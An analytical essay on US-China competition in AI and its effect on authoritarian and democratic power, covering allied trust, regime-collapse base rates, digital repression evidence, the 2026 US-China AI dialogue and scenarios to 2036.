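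Foreign developers can remove some of the filtering from Chinese models whose weights are public. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had avoided. China therefore has less influence through these models than through apps controlled by its companies, which can change the answers at any time. Many small companies will still use the original versions, because retraining takes money and someone has to notice the problem.

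### Would allies trust American AI?

American models don't have to satisfy Chinese censors, but most buyers use the leading ones over the internet, so the supplier or the US government could cut them off. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself, but the court later decided to move to German software.

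American surveillance is also a worry for foreigners abroad, because Section 702 targets them and the reforms before Congress would mainly protect Americans. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon was also about the surveillance of Americans, so a German official who admired it might still feel no safer.

In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. The United States therefore led China by only 10 points, and that lead may since have shrunk. Your Democracy's *god bless america* (2026), a post on an Australian blog critical of Trump, cites a July 2026 Pew survey of 36 countries in which views of China improved across much of the world while trust in American leadership and reliability fell.

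The later survey had no questions about AI, and opinion polls are a poor guide to what governments buy. A defence ministry that distrusts Trump may still choose an American model because it is the most capable. But when two models are about equally good, the buyer could choose the one from the country it trusts more. A court ruling that stopped American agencies from misusing data could then help American companies abroad, even if it made the agencies' work harder. If Washington keeps losing trust, buyers may turn to European companies or to open-weight models from any country that they can run themselves.

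### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, because the technology will soon be powerful enough to enable repression on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power among nations. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead in AI and another in which China remains a serious competitor.

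The company has a commercial interest in this argument, as it does in Amodei's essay, because the export controls it supports would hold back cheaper Chinese competitors. But it also gave up some business for its position when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025, a decision it expected to reduce its revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies on the other side have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, would like to sell more chips to China.

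ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma. It accuses the company of treating its beliefs as beyond question, appealing to private knowledge, and ignoring contrary evidence. The criticism about private knowledge has some force, because outsiders can't test claims about unreleased models. But a government that waited for public proof of what those models can do might not act until China already had them.

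The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a more substantial objection in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries gain power from a new technology mainly by spreading it throughout their economies, which takes decades. Germany led in many chemical discoveries in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from adopting new machine tools across its industries. If AI follows this pattern, a lead in 2028 will matter less than how many ordinary companies can use AI well in the 2030s. Anthropic's argument is stronger if AI speeds up its own development, because a short lead could then grow quickly.

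Even a large American lead in AI would do little for people in China, because the police there don't need frontier models to watch them, though export controls might limit how much text the police can read. So the paper makes a stronger argument about protecting Americans and their allies from China than about protecting Chinese citizens from their government.

Beijing says the United States is the one trying to dominate. China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes dividing countries into ideological camps or using technological monopolies and sanctions to stop others from developing AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This message appeals to governments that can't make advanced chips and don't want to need Washington's permission to buy them.

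China's policy on sharing its AI models may soon become less open. A USCC bulletin of 10 November 2026 lists proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier models. If Beijing adopts the rules and applies them to open-weight releases, foreign companies that built products on Chinese models could keep the versions they had already downloaded but might not get the next one.

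## What could happen by the mid-2030s?

A forecast for the mid-2030s should start with how often governments like China's and America's have fallen in the past. A regime with a 5 percent chance of falling each year has about a 40 percent chance of falling within ten years (1 − 0.95^10). If AI halved the yearly risk to 2.5 percent, the ten-year risk would drop to about 22 percent. That would be a large effect, but nobody could detect it by watching one country, which would probably survive the decade either way.

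### How often regimes fall

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the group its leaders come from and the rules for choosing them, so a country can change dictators without changing regimes. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter of the changes led to democracy.

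About 13 percent of military regimes and about 2 percent of monarchies collapsed each year. About 5 percent of monarchs lost power each year, not counting natural deaths. Leaders of dominant-party regimes, the category that includes China, lost power slightly more often than monarchs, but their regimes were much more likely to outlast them. This implies that a dominant-party regime has roughly a 3 percent or lower chance of collapsing each year.

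| | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Military regime | 13% | 75% |
| Any autocracy, 2001–2017 | 3.8% | 32% |
| Dominant-party regime (inferred) | 3% or less | 26% or less |
| Rich, old democracy (rough ceiling) | 0.3% | 3% |

China's risk is probably below average for its type. The Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet party did. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers 1940 to 2015, confirms that ruling parties make autocracies more stable and finds that a party's origins affect how long it lasts. China's party won a civil war with its own army, and Levitsky and Way argued in a 2022 book that regimes born in violent revolution are unusually durable.

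Xi's future is less certain than the Party's. The average 73-year-old American man has about a one-in-three chance of dying within ten years. Xi gets better medical care than most, but age alone could change China's leadership by 2036.

Democratic breakdown in a country like the United States has almost no precedent. The Monkey Cage's *A new expert survey finds warning signs* (2017) pointed out that no democracy nearly as wealthy or durable had ever broken down. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023) used historical data to estimate that the risk is extremely low for a country with America's income and political history. Treisman notes elsewhere that the democracies that fell in Europe in the 1930s were young; Germany had been democratic for just 15 years.

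Suppose rich, old democracies have together lasted 1,000 country-years without a breakdown. The risk of one could still be above zero. If it were 0.3 percent a year for each country, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no breakdowns over that many country-years. So 0.3 percent is a rough upper limit on the yearly risk, as long as the future resembles the past.

Wealth and age may not protect American democracy. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* argues that the studies showing rich, old democracies to be safe come from an era of coups, whereas today's leaders gradually weaken courts and the press. Liddiard's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* finds that populist movements preceded the breakdowns in the wealthiest democracies ever to become autocracies, including Turkey and Venezuela. Experts surveyed in 2017 put the chance of an American breakdown within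 four years at 11 percent, which would come to 25 percent over ten years. A reasonable estimate of the chance of breakdown by 2036 is probably between 3 and 25 percent. American democracy is more likely to weaken without breaking down.

### Does digital repression keep dictators in power?

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argue in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that technology has made dictatorships last longer. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and those that survived used more digital repression on average than those that collapsed. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since.

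In the working paper *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) combined six expert ratings, such as whether a government monitors social media or shuts down the internet, into one score for digital repression. A regime that scored one point higher had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. If a one-point increase lowered the average yearly risk from 3.8 to 2.5 percent, the ten-year risk would fall from 32 to 22 percent.

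But when the researchers compared each regime with itself over time, an increase in digital repression made no clear difference to its survival. This test is more informative than comparing different regimes, because those that survive differ from those that fall in many other ways. The difference between regimes was also not statistically significant under two other common methods. The researchers say they can't establish that digital repression causes regimes to last longer. Tunisia's government had a higher average digital repression score than China's, and protests still brought it down in 2011.

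The increase from ten years to 25 has another possible explanation. Many weak dictatorships fell around the end of the Cold War, so those that survived to 2000 may already have been the more stable ones.

The evidence on protest is stronger. Within the same country, a one-point increase in digital repression lowered the chance of a protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. This fits what *AI-tocracy* found about local unrest in China. Preventing protests could also help regimes survive. Protests ended 23 percent of the regimes that fell after 2000, while coups, the main danger in the decades Svolik studied, ended about 9 percent.

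Digital repression doesn't seem to replace violence. Governments that increased digital repression also tortured and killed more of their opponents, perhaps because opponents became easier to identify. A mathematical model by Dragu and Lupu, in which rulers and opponents anticipate each other's moves, also predicts that better technology will lead to more abuse and help rulers stop opponents from organising.

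The data end in 2017 and mostly measure censorship and shutdowns, not AI. China was already near the top of the scale, so more censorship and shutdowns might have little effect. AI could plausibly lower the Party's yearly risk from 3 to 2 percent, which would cut its ten-year risk from 26 to 18 percent, but that is a guess.

### Can rivalry itself concentrate power?

Rivalry with another great power gives a government reasons to keep secrets, control AI companies and accept less oversight. Officials in both governments made such arguments in 2026. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, cited the danger from American AI when he called for more Party control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should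 involve humans, Bessent says*.

Trump's conclusion differs from Chen's. In November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Removing rules can leave companies strong enough to refuse a president, but it can also concentrate power if the rules removed are those that limit the president.

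Such statements don't prove that rivalry caused anything, because a leader who wants more power can always find an enemy to cite. Xi began centralising control over the security services in 2013, when relations with Washington were better. Trump's dismissal of inspectors general had no obvious connection to China.

The Cold War is a better test, and its results are mixed. From 1947, the US government investigated the loyalty of its employees, and the FBI later ran secret campaigns to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups. In 1946, Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials that lasted until 1964. The government could gain a similar monopoly on the most capable AI models.

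But the Cold War rivalry also encouraged reform. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping communist propaganda, and two years later the Court ruled against segregated schools. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in response to abuses by the FBI and other agencies, although the Soviet Union was still a powerful enemy. Soviet leaders ended Stalin's mass terror and returned to more collective rule soon after he died in 1953, while the Cold War was intense.

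So rivalry makes concentrating power easier to justify, but not inevitable. The timing of reforms may depend on how tense the rivalry is. American loyalty investigations peaked around the Korean War, while Congress passed the surveillance law after years of détente. If that pattern holds, Congress has a better chance of limiting the government's use of AI during the current truce with China than it would in a crisis over Taiwan.

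### What the US-China dialogue has produced

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Beijing calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". The two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

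On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

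VOA reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. By the start of December, the known results were an agreement to create an incident channel, a spoken understanding about military AI and a promise of further cooperation.

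The announced topics do not include domestic surveillance, political persuasion or the concentration of power. Neither government is likely to let the other question how it polices its own citizens. The military understanding wouldn't prevent an AI-enabled coup, because a robot army that obeyed one person would still have a human in charge. A rule against such coups would have to require approval from several people who could refuse.

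The incident channel might still help during a coup. If plotters used AI to disable government networks, officials could mistake this for an attack by the other country, and a quick message might stop them from retaliating.

### Why the answer could change between 2028 and 2036

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 depend on how large America's technological lead is, but two political uncertainties could matter as much. The first is whether control of AI in China shifts further toward one leader or stays divided among agencies. The second is whether American institutions limit how the federal government uses AI or fail to do so. Together, these uncertainties give four possible outcomes, which are informed guesses.

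The benefits of concentrated power may appear before the harms. Suppose a leader whom nobody can stop gains one point of national power a year by acting quickly, but has a 10 percent chance each year of making a blunder that loses 15 points. After two years, there is an 81 percent chance that he has made no blunders and looks successful. After ten years, there is a 65 percent chance that he has made at least one and left his country weaker than when he started.

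### China becomes more personal and US institutions hold

At the end of 2026, given Xi's purges and the American midterm elections, the most likely outcome seems to be that China appears to do well at first but the United States gains more by the mid-2030s. China could appear to be doing well by 2028 because Xi could order agencies to share their data and give scarce chips to the projects he favoured, while American agencies might have to obtain warrants and answer to Congress. By 2036 the United States would probably have gained more, because it would have discovered more of its mistakes and kept more of its allies' trust.

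Xi's position would make this outcome unstable. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of leaders ousted from personal dictatorships faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent in dominant-party regimes. They also cite research showing that dictators who fear such punishment are more likely to start wars. A war over Taiwan could greatly weaken either country. China could also recover if Xi died and his successors kept his AI systems but returned to collective rule, since they might then get better advice.

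### China becomes more personal and US institutions give way

China would probably gain relative to the United States, which would have more to lose. Allies would have less reason to trust American AI, and federal officials would have less freedom to report bad news. The United States would still have far more computing power, so China's gain might be small. Other countries could gain more than either by offering themselves as safer suppliers.

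Relations would depend heavily on the two countries' leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times. Their friendship can calm a dispute quickly, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor could inherit his powers without his friendship with Xi, and few people in either capital could stop a leader's mistake. If American voters restored the checks on the president in 2028 or 2032, the United States could regain the advantage, because China might have to wait for Xi to leave before making a similar change.

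### China stays divided and US institutions hold

The balance of power would then depend less on domestic politics and more on chips, factories and the spread of AI through each economy. That would favour the United States while it kept its large lead in computing power. China could gain in the 2030s if it learned to mass-produce advanced chips. China's leaders would probably be better informed than under personal rule, though its agencies would still withhold data from one another.

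A shock could end this arrangement in either country. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a devastating AI-enabled attack could undo new limits as quickly. In China, one agency could use a succession struggle to take over other agencies' systems. Without such a shock, this outcome offers the best chance of a lasting agreement between the two countries, because each country's promises would depend less on its leader.

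### China stays divided and US institutions give way

The United States might gain at first. A president could direct the leading AI companies, combine federal data and use the best models for weapons and cyber operations with little resistance. If AI then sped up its own development, an early US lead could become very hard to overcome. This is the strongest argument that concentrating power at home could make the country stronger abroad.

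If AI progress stayed gradual, China would probably gain power relative to the United States by 2036. Some engineers there would refuse to help the US government, and more American allies would look for other suppliers. China might seem more predictable than the United States, though its censorship would still put off many buyers. States, courts and companies would continue to resist the president, so a disputed election in 2028 could lead either to a recovery of American institutions or to a much deeper crisis.

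### Signs to watch

| Sign | Date or threshold | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Congress restores Section 702 | By 17 March 2027, with or without a warrant rule | A warrant rule would show that Congress can still limit surveillance |
| Xi rebuilds the Central Military Commission | At the 2027 party congress: at least five members, most of them commanders, or no more than three members | A larger commission would point to divided control, a smaller one to personal rule |
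| The US and China publish their military AI agreement | By the end of 2027, with a list of decisions that need a human | The agreement could outlast the two leaders |
| A senior US official tells federal officers not to enforce a court order | Any clear case by the end of 2028 | American institutions are giving way |
| The gap between the best US and Chinese models changes sharply | Under 3 months or over 12 on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2028 | Technology may affect the balance of power more than domestic politics does |
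| V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the US moves | Above 0.62 or below 0.51 for 2028 | The change since 2025 is probably larger than the uncertainty in the estimate |

Open defiance of a court would be the clearest of these signs. The size of the military commission is more ambiguous, since Xi could appoint seven loyalists who never disagree with him. A new purge or police contract would be weaker evidence, because either could happen whether control is personal or divided.

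A larger warning sign, with no obvious date, would be either country giving one person sole command of enough armed machines to control its capital. The rates at which governments have fallen in the past would then no longer be a good guide to how likely that country's government is to fall.
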